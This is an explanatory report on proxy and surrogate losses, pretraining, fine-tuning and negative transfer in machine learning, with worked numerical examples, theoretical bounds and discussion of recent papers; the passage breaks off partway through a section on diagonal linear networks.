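# Proxy losses and target losses: when pretraining on substitute tasks helps a model and when it leads to worse solutions

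## What a proxy loss is and the three ways it is used

A proxy loss is a measure of error that developers train a model to reduce instead of, before or alongside the target loss, which measures the error they care about. For example, a hospital that wants a network to find tumours may have only a few hundred labelled scans, so it first trains the network on a million labelled photographs of everyday objects. Woodworth, Mishchenko and Bach observe in *Two Losses Are Better Than One* (2023) that almost every application of machine learning uses some stand-in for its true objective. A proxy works only to the extent that solutions that are good for it are also good for the target, or can become so with further training.

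### Loss, minimum and gradient descent

Here, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A straight line fitted to data points has two weights, and a large neural network has billions. The loss is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. For a model that predicts house prices, the loss might be the average squared difference between the predicted and actual prices.

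Training is a search for weights that make the loss small. A minimum is a setting of the weights where no small change lowers the loss. Some losses have a single minimum, like a bowl. Neural network losses usually have many minima, some lower than others, and often have valleys along which the loss hardly changes.

The standard way of searching is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves each weight a little way downhill:

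θ_new = θ_old − η × (slope of the loss at θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. By default, the weights start as small random numbers (random initialisation). If all the weights in a layer started equal, they would receive equal updates, and the layer's units would all compute the same thing. Training from scratch means running gradient descent on the target data from random weights. It is the baseline for judging whether a proxy was worth using.

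The goal of training is a low error on future cases, but nobody can compute that error, so training lowers the error on a finite sample instead. Woodworth and colleagues also count this as a classic use of a stand-in. The word "proxy" is more useful for a substitution that someone chose to make, but the gap between the sample and future cases matters later in this report because a small sample leaves some weights undetermined.

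### What developers substitute, and why

Labels for the target task are often scarce, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists expensive annotation and privacy concerns among the reasons. Woodworth and colleagues note that engineers may have to wait for a physical robot to carry out its instructions to get a single gradient for its controller, at some risk to the robot and anything near it. Sometimes the true measure of error has no usable gradient.

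In that last case a developer can keep the data and the task and change only the formula, which makes the proxy a surrogate loss. For example, the natural target loss for a filter that sorts email into spam and legitimate mail is the 0–1 error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A slight change to a weight usually changes none of the filter's answers, so the slope of this loss is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights. Developers therefore minimise a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the filter's score for a message, positive if it points to the right answer and negative if it points to the wrong one. This loss falls smoothly as m rises, from about 2.13 at m = −2 to 0.69 at m = 0 and 0.13 at m = 2, so every small improvement in the score reduces it slightly.

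Other proxies keep the task and change the data. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) uses VisDA, among other image collections, in its experiments. VisDA has a training set of 152,000 pictures rendered from 3D models and a test set of 72,000 real images, both with the same 12 categories of object. Nobody has to label the rendered pictures, because whoever renders a model already knows what it depicts. A robot simulator is the same type of proxy.

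A developer can also train the model on a different task. For example, developers commonly train a network to fill in words blanked out of ordinary text before training it to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The missing words are the answers, so any text can be used. In computer vision, the best-known proxy is naming the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Changing the task usually means changing the data too, as in the hospital's case.

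### Deploying, mixing or starting from a proxy

The simplest way to use a proxy is to minimise it and deploy the resulting model without further training on the target. Surrogate losses are normally used this way. For example, developers don't retrain a spam filter on the 0–1 error after training it on a surrogate. Deploying a robot controller in a factory straight after training it in a simulator is another example. This use depends on the proxy's minima lying near the target's, and Woodworth and colleagues warn that the idiosyncrasies of a simulator or of synthetic data can move them away.

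Developers can instead add the proxy loss to the target loss and minimise the sum in a single training run. A side task used this way is called an auxiliary task. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from SiATL, a method for adapting language models. SiATL adds a language-modelling loss to the loss of the new task, which makes the network less likely to forget what it learned earlier.

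In the third use, developers first train the model on the proxy (pretraining) and then continue training its weights on target data (fine-tuning). Before fine-tuning, they usually replace the network's last layer, which produced answers to the proxy task, with a new one that has random weights. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, stress that fine-tuning differs from ordinary training on the target only in the initial values of the weights.

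### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the model has a single weight θ. The target loss is ½(θ − 2)², with its minimum at θ = 2, and the proxy loss is ½θ², with its minimum at θ = 0. Their slopes are θ − 2 and θ, respectively.

Deployed as it is, the proxy solution θ = 0 has a target loss of ½ × 2² = 2.

With equal weighting in joint training, the slope of the sum is 2θ − 2, which is zero at θ = 1. The target loss there is 0.5, and further training on the sum won't lower it, because θ = 1 is the minimum of the sum. Reducing the proxy's weight to a tenth of the target's moves the minimum to about θ = 1.82 and lowers the target loss to about 0.017. Some error remains as long as the proxy has any weight.

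Fine-tuning starts at θ = 0 and follows only the slope of the target loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 2, so the first step reaches 0.2 and the second 0.38. After ten steps the distance is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, and the loss is about 0.24. After fifty steps the loss is about 0.00005.

| Use of the proxy | Final θ | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
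| Deployed as it is | 0 | 2 |
| Trained jointly, equal weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Starting point, ten fine-tuning steps | about 1.30 | about 0.24 |
| Starting point, unlimited steps | 2 | 0 |

An auxiliary task therefore influences the weights throughout training, while pretraining only sets where fine-tuning starts. This distinction can be less clear when fine-tuning includes a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights θ₀. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses fine-tuning with such a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖². In the one-weight example, θ₀ is 0, so with λ = 1 the penalty is identical to the proxy loss and fine-tuning stops at θ = 1, as joint training does.

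A proxy with the wrong minimum can also be used throughout a run without spoiling it. Woodworth and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses both losses at every step but corrects the proxy's slope with a fresh slope from the target. The algorithm keeps the proxy's curvature, meaning how quickly its slope changes. The two losses in the example have the same curvature and differ only in their minima. One step of the algorithm from θ = 0, with a step size of 10, lands at about 1.82, whereas plain gradient descent with that step size would overshoot to 20. The paper's guarantees are for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and a neural network's loss is generally not convex.

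The bottom row of the table shows that enough fine-tuning removes every trace of the starting point. What the model trained on first does not matter in this example because the target loss has one minimum and fine-tuning can run for as long as needed. The starting point has a lasting effect only if fine-tuning is short, the target loss has several minima, or the target data do not determine every weight.

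The ten-step case is an example of short training. As an example with several minima, a target loss could have a deep minimum at θ = 2, a shallower one at θ = −1 and a ridge between them at θ = 0.5. Gradient descent in small steps from the proxy solution at θ = 0 would converge to the shallower minimum, and training longer wouldn't change that, while a random start at θ = 1 would have led to the deeper one.

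A second weight is needed to illustrate the case where the target data do not fix the weights. Suppose the model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the target data consist of one example, with inputs (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Gradient descent moves both weights by equal amounts here, so from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and from a pretrained start of (3, 1) it ends at (2, 0). Both solutions have zero loss on the target data, but for a new input of (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. The target data are not enough to determine which is right. Shachaf and colleagues generalize this result to linear models with fewer examples than weights: fine-tuning sets the weights along the directions that the examples cover and leaves them at their pretrained values along all other directions. Large networks with little target data are plausibly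 in a similar position, which is why pretraining can help them so much but can also mislead them.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when a model does worse on the target than it would have without the proxy. Wang and colleagues measure it as an algorithm's target error with the proxy data minus its target error without that data, so a positive difference means the proxy did harm. Jiang and colleagues apply the definition to pretraining by comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch.

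In the one-weight example, whether the proxy helps after ten steps depends on the random start it is compared with. Ten steps from the proxy solution left a loss of 0.24. The proxy does harm compared with a random start at θ = 1, which would leave a loss of 0.06, but helps compared with one at θ = −2, which would leave 0.97. With unlimited steps, all three starts would reach the same loss.

The definition specifies the "same algorithm" for two reasons. If the model were compared with the best that any algorithm could do on the target data alone, a poor algorithm that ignored the proxy data would count as a case of negative transfer, which is absurd. If the best algorithm were used on both sides, negative transfer could never occur, because the best algorithm can always ignore the proxy data. Wang and colleagues give both arguments and conclude that the gap depends on the particular algorithm.

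It also depends on the amount of target data. In one of their tests, a network learned to recognise 31 kinds of object in photographs from an SLR camera, with the help of labelled pictures from Amazon's website. The method, DANN, trains the network to extract similar features from both sets of pictures.

| Share of target training images with labels | Accuracy with Amazon pictures | Accuracy without them |
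|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 78.6% | 50.2% |
| 30% | 80.2% | 78.7% |
| 50% | 84.5% | 89.1% |

The Amazon pictures were the same in every row. Accuracy with them rose down the table, but accuracy without them rose faster, so they went from indispensable to harmful. The networks in both columns started from ImageNet weights, so "without the proxy" means only without the Amazon pictures, and the table doesn't show how a network starting from random weights would have done.

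### What a fair comparison holds equal

To credit a result to pretraining, an experimenter has to train the comparison model from scratch on the same target data, tune it as carefully as the pretrained model, and give it an amount of computation suited to the question.

Testing with one amount of target data is not enough, because the gap changes with the amount, as the table above shows. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), which covers recordings of brain activity, compares each pretrained network with a randomly initialised copy at six budgets of labelled data. It summarises the results as the average gain over all tasks at each budget. That is a sensible overall measure, but a positive average can hide negative transfer on some tasks.

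Training two models with the same settings does not ensure that they are equally well tuned. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on electrical signals from muscles, compares pairs of models that differ only in the initial weights of the main network. Each pair shares its architecture, data splits, optimiser settings, maximum training budget and rule for choosing the final checkpoint. This isolates the effect of the starting point for one set of training settings. However, both models trained with a learning rate of 0.00006, and a rate that suits weights already near a good solution may be too small for random ones. A stricter test would search for the best learning rate separately for each model, with the same number of attempts.

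Part of the apparent benefit of pretraining can come from the length of training, since a model that starts from random weights may need to train for longer. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) trained a small image network, EfficientNet-B0, from random weights for at most 20 passes through the data and, in a separate run, for up to 100. The version that started from ImageNet weights had at most 20. Even on the long schedule, which took about five times as long as the pretrained version's training, the scratch network finished 3.29 percentage points behind on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 10.10 behind on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 17.54 behind on Tiny ImageNet. Shahriar ran each setting once, so the decimals are unreliable. Shahriar also points out that Tiny ImageNet is derived from ImageNet, so the proxy and target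 data were not properly separate in that comparison.

A model trained from scratch can also stop improving. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) reports that a model trained from scratch on 450 target examples levelled off at an error of around 1.7%, well above the fine-tuned model's error, even with a much larger training budget. If the model trained from scratch was properly tuned, short training can't explain the gap, and the remaining explanations are that the target loss has several minima or that 450 examples don't fully determine the weights.

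Someone who downloads a free pretrained model can fairly start counting computation at fine-tuning, but someone deciding whether to pretrain a model has to count pretraining too. *μpscaling small models* (2026) reports computation both with and without the initial training for a related method, in which a trained small network supplies the initial weights of a wider one. A wide GPT-2 language model initialized this way reached the best loss of its scratch-trained counterpart with 17% of the computation, or 45% with the small model's training included. For a ResNet image network, the figures were 50% and 75%.

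## Theory: when minimising a proxy also minimises the target

In the one-weight example, we could compute both minima and see how much higher the target loss was at the proxy's minimum than at its own. For a real model, nobody knows where the target's minimum is, so theorists look for conditions under which a low proxy loss guarantees a low target loss. These guarantees are strongest for surrogate losses, which change only the loss formula, and weaker when the data or the task also changes.

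### Surrogate losses on the same data

In the spam filter example, suppose a fraction η of the messages with a given set of features are legitimate and the rest are spam. The filter gives these messages a score s and lets them through if s is positive. It makes as few mistakes as possible only if s is positive when η is above ½ and negative when η is below ½.

The average logistic loss on these messages is

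η log(1 + e^(−s)) + (1 − η) log(1 + e^s)

and its slope is zero at s = log(η/(1 − η)). That is about 0.85 for η = 0.7 and about −0.85 for η = 0.3. The sign is right for every η, so the score that minimises the logistic loss also minimises the 0–1 error on these messages. A surrogate with this property is classification-calibrated. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) found a simple test for convex surrogates. Such a loss is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0 (m, as before, is positive for right answers). The logistic loss passes, and so does the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

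Calibration concerns one input at a time. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) recounts work by Tong Zhang, Bartlett and colleagues, and Ingo Steinwart showing that, in two-class problems, calibration is equivalent to Bayes-consistency, which concerns whole models. If a surrogate is Bayes-consistent, any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has a 0–1 error approaching its lowest possible value.

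"Lowest possible" here means the lowest that any function could reach. In the argument, the filter can pick the best score for each input separately, but a real model has a limited number of weights, and changing them to improve its score on one input may worsen its score on another.

### When the model cannot represent every function

A small example shows how badly a model that minimises a proxy can do on the target. In 90% of cases the input is x = 1 and the correct label is +. In the other 10%, x = 10 and the correct label is −. The model has one weight w and predicts the sign of wx. Any positive w is right at x = 1 and wrong at x = 10, so its error is 10%. Any negative w does the reverse, so its error is 90%.

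The average logistic loss is 0.9 log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(10w)). Its slope at w = 0 is −0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × 10 × ½ = +0.05. Because the loss is convex and this slope is positive, the minimum is at a negative w, about −0.018.

| w | Logistic loss | 0–1 error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.018 (the minimum) | 0.693 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.711 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.282 | 10% |

The logistic loss grows with the size of a mistake, while the 0–1 error only counts mistakes. The rare cases have an input ten times as large, so a positive w produces a few large mistakes whose logistic loss outweighs the many small gains at x = 1. More data would not help, because the percentages already describe the whole population.

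The logistic loss is calibrated, so the failure comes from combining it with this model. If the model has an intercept and predicts the sign of wx + b, the weights w = −1 and b = 5 give scores of 4 and −5 and classify every case correctly. Scaling up both weights then brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to zero. Conversely, Zhong cites work by Long and Servedio in which losses that are not Bayes-consistent did better, for a restricted class of models, than one that is.

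Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, analyse a type of guarantee that takes the model class into account, where the class H is the set of functions that the model can represent. They call these guarantees H-consistency bounds, and the bounds have the form

target excess + target gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap)

The excess is the model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in the class. Γ is an increasing function. The minimizability gap is the lowest expected loss that a single model in the class can reach, minus the expected loss if the best model in the class could be chosen separately for each input.

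In the example, a large positive w makes the logistic loss almost zero at x = 1, and a large negative w does the same at x = 10. If w could be chosen separately for each input, the loss would therefore be zero. The best single w has a loss of 0.693, so the surrogate gap is 0.693. The gap for the 0–1 error is 0.1. At the logistic minimum, the surrogate excess is zero, the left side of the bound is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the right side, Γ(0.693), is almost exactly 1. The bound holds but is useless here, because no error rate can exceed 1.

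The bound becomes informative when the gaps vanish, which happens if the class contains every function or if some model in the class fits the problem perfectly. Mao and colleagues consider the latter case the relevant one for complex neural networks. For the logistic loss, Γ(ε) is then close to √(2ε) when ε is small. An excess logistic loss of 0.005 guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best, and guaranteeing 5 points requires a quarter of that excess, 0.00125. Mao and colleagues prove that this square-root rate applies to the smooth losses in common use, including the cross-entropy loss of most neural classifiers. The hinge loss, which consists of straight segments, has a better, linear rate. Because the smooth losses share a rate, Mao and colleagues treat the gaps as the main basis for choosing between them.

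Replacing the 0–1 error with a smooth surrogate carries little theoretical risk for a large network that can fit its task almost perfectly, but there is no such assurance for small or heavily constrained models.

### Proxy data from another source

Changing the data introduces errors that a perfect fit to the proxy can't remove. Suppose a developer trains on rendered pictures (the source) and deploys the model on photographs (the target), with the same categories in both. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for this situation in 2007, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) restate in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the sample, it is

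target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error

The source error is how often the model is wrong on source data. The divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The joint error is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single model in the class achieves.

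To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the model with the smallest joint error. When h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the models' rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus the divergence. When the models disagree on a source input, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus the divergence plus the joint error of h*, which is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

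More source data shrinks the sampling term and helps the developer find a model with low source error. It doesn't change the other two terms, which depend on the two populations and on the model class.

When the joint error is large, some of what a model learns from the source is false for the target. For example, "unpredictable" is usually praise in a film review but usually a complaint in a car review. Suppose the source and target inputs have the same distribution, but 30% of them have the opposite label in the target. The divergence is then zero, but a model that learns the source perfectly has a target error of 30%, and more source data would only make it more confident in its wrong answers.

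A different problem, missing support, arises when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A model that outputs 1 only between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both, so the joint error is zero. But even unlimited source data determine only the left end of this interval, because every interval that starts at −½ and ends above 0 fits the source perfectly. The right end is left undetermined, much as one example left two weights undetermined in the previous section. If the interval ends at 1½, the target error is zero, and if it ends below 1 or above 2, the target error is 50%.

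DANN, the method behind the earlier test with Amazon pictures, tries to make the source and target look alike to the model. This reduces the divergence, but Zhao and colleagues use their example to show that it can also raise the joint error. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. After the shift, however, the source label is 1 above ½ and the target label is 1 below ½. A model that is right about the source at any point is wrong about the target there, and vice versa, so its two errors always add up to 1, and the joint error rises from 0 to 1.

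Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment forces some error whenever the labels occur in different proportions in the source and target data. Suppose 90% of source pictures and 50% of target pictures show cats. If the model's features have the same distribution in both sets, it must predict "cat" equally often in both. Whatever that rate is, its error rates on the two sets add up to at least 40%.

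Developers can estimate one part of the bound, the divergence between source and target inputs, without target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes training a classifier to tell source inputs, labelled 0, from target inputs, labelled 1. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can do no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. This improves on an earlier version of the bound, which used the largest difference in probability that the two populations give to any event. That difference can't in general be estimated from finite samples, and it doesn't take the model class into account.

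The measured divergence depends on how flexible the classifier is. Redko and colleagues give an example in which a linear classifier failed to separate two mixed samples that a nonlinear one separated fairly well. A deep image network could probably tell almost any rendered picture from a photograph, so the divergence would be near 1 and the bound would be vacuous. A high divergence is therefore poor evidence that a proxy will do harm. For example, the Amazon pictures look quite different from SLR photographs, but they were indispensable when no target labels were available.

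The joint error is harder to check because it depends on target labels. Redko and colleagues list the bound among those with a term that developers cannot estimate. They also list several impossibility results for learners who have only unlabelled target data. In practice, a developer therefore needs some labelled target examples to rule out a large joint error.

The bound also applies to a single fixed model, so it covers a model trained on the proxy and deployed without further training. It doesn't predict the model's performance after fine-tuning, which can remove only some of the bias from the source.

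### The distance between minima

To connect a proxy with fine-tuning, it helps to look at weights instead of answers. Let θ_P be the weights at the end of pretraining and θ_T the nearest minimum of the target loss. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, expand the target loss around θ_T. A standard expansion has three parts: the loss at θ_T, the slope there times the displacement, and half the curvature times the squared displacement. The slope at a minimum is zero, so the middle part disappears, leaving

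L(θ_P) − L(θ_T) = ½ × ‖θ_P − θ_T‖² × s

where L is the target loss and s is the directional sharpness. This is the curvature along the straight line between the two points, measured at some point on that line. In the one-weight example from the previous section the distance was 2 and the curvature 1, and the formula gives the excess loss of 2 found there.

Direction matters because a loss can be steep along one weight and nearly flat along another. For a target loss of ½(100a² + b²), being off by one unit in a costs 50, while being off by one unit in b costs 0.5. A proxy solution can be far from the target's minimum and still be good if the distance lies along flat directions. (Sharpness also matters for language models that become harder to fine-tune after very long pretraining.)

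The formula holds for any smooth loss, so it can't be used on its own to predict which proxies work. Chen and colleagues claim that two models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how far they are from the minima of new tasks, and that a developer can influence this distance during pretraining.

Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. Each source has its own loss with its own minimum, and pretraining minimises the average of these losses. The same average loss can arise in two ways. The sources may have deep minima that lie far apart, so that the model sits between them and fits no source well, or they may have shallower minima that lie close together.

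The theorem treats an idealised version. Every source loss is a bowl with the same curvature a and the same depth c, and the sources' minima scatter around a centre with variance σ². The K training sources and the new task are independent draws from the same distribution. Pretraining then ends at the average of the K source minima. Since that average is itself computed from those minima, it lies slightly closer to them than to the minimum of a new task:

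expected pretraining loss = c + (a/2)(1 − 1/K)σ²

expected loss on a new task = c + (a/2)(1 + 1/K)σ²

The new-task loss exceeds the pretraining loss by aσ²/K. With a = 1 and K = 2 sources, a solution with c = 0.5 and σ² = 2 has a pretraining loss of 1.0 and a new-task loss of 2.0. A solution with c = 0.9 and σ² = 0.4 has the same pretraining loss, but its new-task loss is 1.2.

The difference shrinks as the number of sources grows. With fifty sources instead of two, the same two variances give differences of 0.04 and 0.008. Chen and colleagues say that real pretraining mixtures often have more than fifty sources, so the theorem by itself predicts a small effect.

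### The Nexus experiments

Finding every source's minimum at every training step would take far too much computation. Nexus, the method Chen and colleagues propose, instead steers training towards weights at which the slopes for different sources point in similar directions. Ordinary training adds up the slopes from several small batches of text at the same weights and then takes one step. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, then gives the copy's total movement to the ordinary optimiser as if it were the slope. Because earlier batches have already shifted the weights at which each later batch's slope is computed, the total movement includes an extra push towards weights where the batches' slopes agree. Nexus needs the same number of passes through the model as ordinary training.

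Chen and colleagues trained language models of five sizes with Nexus on a ByteDance corpus, and trained comparison models with AdamW, a standard optimiser, using identical settings. The models ranged from 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters, excluding word embeddings (3 billion including them). At every size, the two pretraining losses differed by less than 0.01, but the Nexus model had higher average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Its lead grew with size, from 0.8 percentage points to 1.5, 1.7, 2.6 and 3.2.

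The most striking result was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the largest model's accuracy rose from 44% to 59%. For context, the table shows the other comparisons at this size, with AdamW first and Nexus second in each cell.

| Training of the 3B model | Pretraining loss | GSM8K accuracy | Average accuracy | Average benchmark loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 1.606 / 1.602 | 44% / 59% | 37.1% / 40.3% | 1.633 / 1.601 |
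| Twice as much text | 1.591 / 1.588 | 54% / 62% | 38.0% / 41.7% | 1.623 / 1.593 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 1.526 / 1.528 | 60% / 59% | 41.0% / 43.4% | 1.572 / 1.541 |

The 15-point gain disappears under a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, mainly because AdamW does much better with it. Under the cosine schedule, Nexus gained 9 points on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, but lost almost 7 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The average benchmark loss fell by about 0.03 in all three comparisons while the pretraining loss hardly moved, which is better evidence for the main claim than the GSM8K score.

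It is less clear whether shorter distances caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues continued training each 3B model on each benchmark to find a nearby minimum, then measured how far the weights had moved. The distance fell from 3.418 to 3.326 for GSM8K, but only from 3.775 to 3.766 for MATH500. The excess loss depends on the squared distance, which fell by about 0.5% for MATH500. The model's total loss on MATH500 was 1.054, so if sharpness and depth stayed the same, the shorter distance could have lowered the loss by at most 0.005, but it fell by 0.028. Unless the search missed the nearest minimum, most of this gain must have another cause, such as a change in direction or sharpness.

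At the strongest setting Chen and colleagues tried for increasing agreement, the slopes agreed most, but the pretraining loss rose to 1.622 and average accuracy fell to 37.7%, close to the AdamW baseline. In other comparisons, pretraining loss was still a good guide to benchmark performance. Muon, a newer optimiser, lowered pretraining loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and its benchmark losses were about what AdamW would have had at the same pretraining loss. Combining Muon with Nexus worked worse than combining AdamW with Nexus.

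The most questionable assumption is that the target task is drawn from the same distribution as the training sources. People choose target tasks because they need them, and often because ordinary data cover them badly. If the sources' minima cluster around 0, the target's minimum is at 5, and the curvature is 1, the excess loss on the target is about 12.5, and tightening the cluster barely changes it. A hospital that pretrains a model on photographs of everyday objects could easily be in this position.

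When Chen and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in the training mixture from 10% to 70%, the benefit of Nexus on mathematics shrank, while its benefit on general knowledge rose from 1.1 to 5.8 points. Nexus therefore seems to help with subjects that make up a small part of the mixture, but this experiment doesn't test whether it helps with targets that the mixture leaves out altogether.

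### Coverage as a guide to later performance

If models with equal pretraining losses can perform differently, developers need a better measure for choosing between them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for Best-of-N sampling, in which a language model produces N answers to a question and a checker, such as a program that runs the model's code, picks the best. The paper argues that success in this setting depends on whether the model gives good answers enough probability to appear within N attempts.

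The coverage profile at N is the probability that, for a question and answer drawn from the data, the answer's true probability is at least N times the probability the model assigns it. The profile is a failure rate, so lower is better. For example, if an answer's true probability is 20% and the model assigns it 0.1%, the ratio is 200, so the answer counts as covered for N = 1,000 but not for N = 100.

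Language model pretraining usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the correct continuations. This average depends on both how often the model fails and how badly. Suppose each question has one right answer. Model A is certain of it on 99% of questions and gives it a probability of e^(−100) on the other 1%. Model B is certain of it on 90% of questions and gives it a probability of e^(−5), or about 0.7%, on the rest. The cross-entropy is 1.0 for model A and only 0.5 for model B, even though model B fails on ten times as many questions.

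| Attempts per question | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | about 10% |
| 100 | 1% | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 0.01% |

Which model is better depends on the number of attempts, which a single average can't capture. Cross-entropy bounds the failure rate only loosely. The bound depends on the loss summed over the whole answer, which generally grows with the answer's length, so for long answers it guarantees a low failure rate only after an astronomical number of attempts.

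Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary next-word training can achieve good coverage even where the cross-entropy is poor. Their simplest case is an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A sample of 500 examples has about a 61% chance of not containing the event, and the model that best fits such a sample gives the event a probability of zero. That model's expected cross-entropy on new data is infinite, because −log(0) is infinite, yet it leaves only 0.1% of cases uncovered. Their general theorem bounds the coverage failure, and the bound falls as the amount of data grows and does not explicitly depend on answer length. The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution.

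They also trained models on a graph reasoning task. The gap between the model's distribution and the true one, which is cross-entropy minus a constant, shrank throughout training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When the models had many attempts, coverage was the better predictor of success.

Good coverage of the pretraining data helps with a target task only if the data contain good answers to it. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that if a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, the model's failure rate on the target can be up to ten times its coverage failure on the data, and the model needs ten times as many attempts. If the data contain no correct answers, which is the language-model version of missing support, their result gives no guarantee. Coverage usually can't be measured directly, because it depends on the true probabilities. It can be measured when a model learns to imitate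 another model whose probabilities are available. For other cases, Chen, Huang and colleagues propose selecting checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) through tournaments that compare candidates on measurable stand-ins for coverage.

### Free energy as a criterion for choosing checkpoints

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, focus on fine-tuning. A checkpoint is a good starting point if many settings of the weights near it do well on the target. Their measure, the downstream free energy, is

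F = −log ∫ e^(−m K(w)) φ(w) dw

where the integral runs over weights w close to the checkpoint, K(w) is the target loss measured from the best possible value, m is the number of target examples and φ(w) is a prior weighting. Many good weights nearby make the integral large and F small, so lower is better. For large m,

F ≈ m × K(best nearby weights) + λ log m

The first part measures how well weights near the checkpoint can fit the target. In the second, λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower when good weights take up more of the space around the optimum.

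The balance between the two parts of F depends on the amount of target data. Suppose checkpoint A has a best nearby loss of 0.01 and λ = 20, and checkpoint B has 0.05 and λ = 5. With 1,000 target examples, F is about 148 for A and 85 for B, so B is preferable despite its worse fit. With 10,000 examples, F is about 284 for A and 546 for B, so A is preferable.

Computing F requires target data, which a developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have. Munn and Wei therefore define a pretraining free energy the same way, but from pretraining data alone. They prove that it is an upper bound on the downstream free energy under certain conditions on how the two distributions differ. They also pretrained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum (which carries part of each step into the next). Checkpoints with lower pretraining free energy reached higher accuracy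 after fine-tuning, averaged over five random seeds, and the correlation was stronger than for the other pretraining measures they tested.

This evidence is correlational. Learning rate, batch size and momentum affect many properties of a network at once, so a property other than free energy may explain the result. Most of the network's weights changed only slowly in Munn and Wei's fine-tuning runs, which suits a measure based on nearby weights, and the result may not carry over to long fine-tuning with large steps. Munn and Wei also point out that rescaling the weights of some networks changes the free energy without changing any output, although common components such as normalisation layers prevent this.

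Like the Nexus theorem, the criterion depends on the target resembling the pretraining data in some respect. A checkpoint with many good weights nearby for naming everyday objects is a promising start for naming birds. But it may have few good weights nearby for reading scans, even if its pretraining free energy is the lowest of all the candidates.

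## Theory: how a proxy starting point changes the final solution

Many good solutions can lie near the same checkpoint but give different answers on new cases. The weights at the start of fine-tuning help determine which of these solutions training reaches, and for some simple networks theorists can calculate this effect exactly.

### Many perfect fits

A linear model's weights must satisfy n equations to fit n examples perfectly. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the weights can move in at least 900 independent directions without changing any prediction on the training data. The training procedure determines which of the perfect fits the model reaches, and its tendency to reach certain fits is called its implicit bias.

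For a plain linear model, as in the earlier example with two weights, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. In a network with several layers, the starting weights also affect how fast each part of the network learns. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed that the overall size of the initial weights can determine whether training is "lazy" or "rich". With large initial weights, training is lazy, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features, which are properties of the input that the network computes. With small initial weights, training is rich, and the features change.

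### A network with one coefficient per feature

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze how the starting point affects fine-tuning in a diagonal linear network. This network multiplies each input feature by a first-layer weight w and an output weight v, then adds up the results. Each feature has its own weights, so the product vw is its coefficient. To allow both signs, each feature has a positive and a negative pathway, and its coefficient is β = v₊w₊ − v₋w₋. The two pathways start with equal weights, so every coefficient starts at zero.

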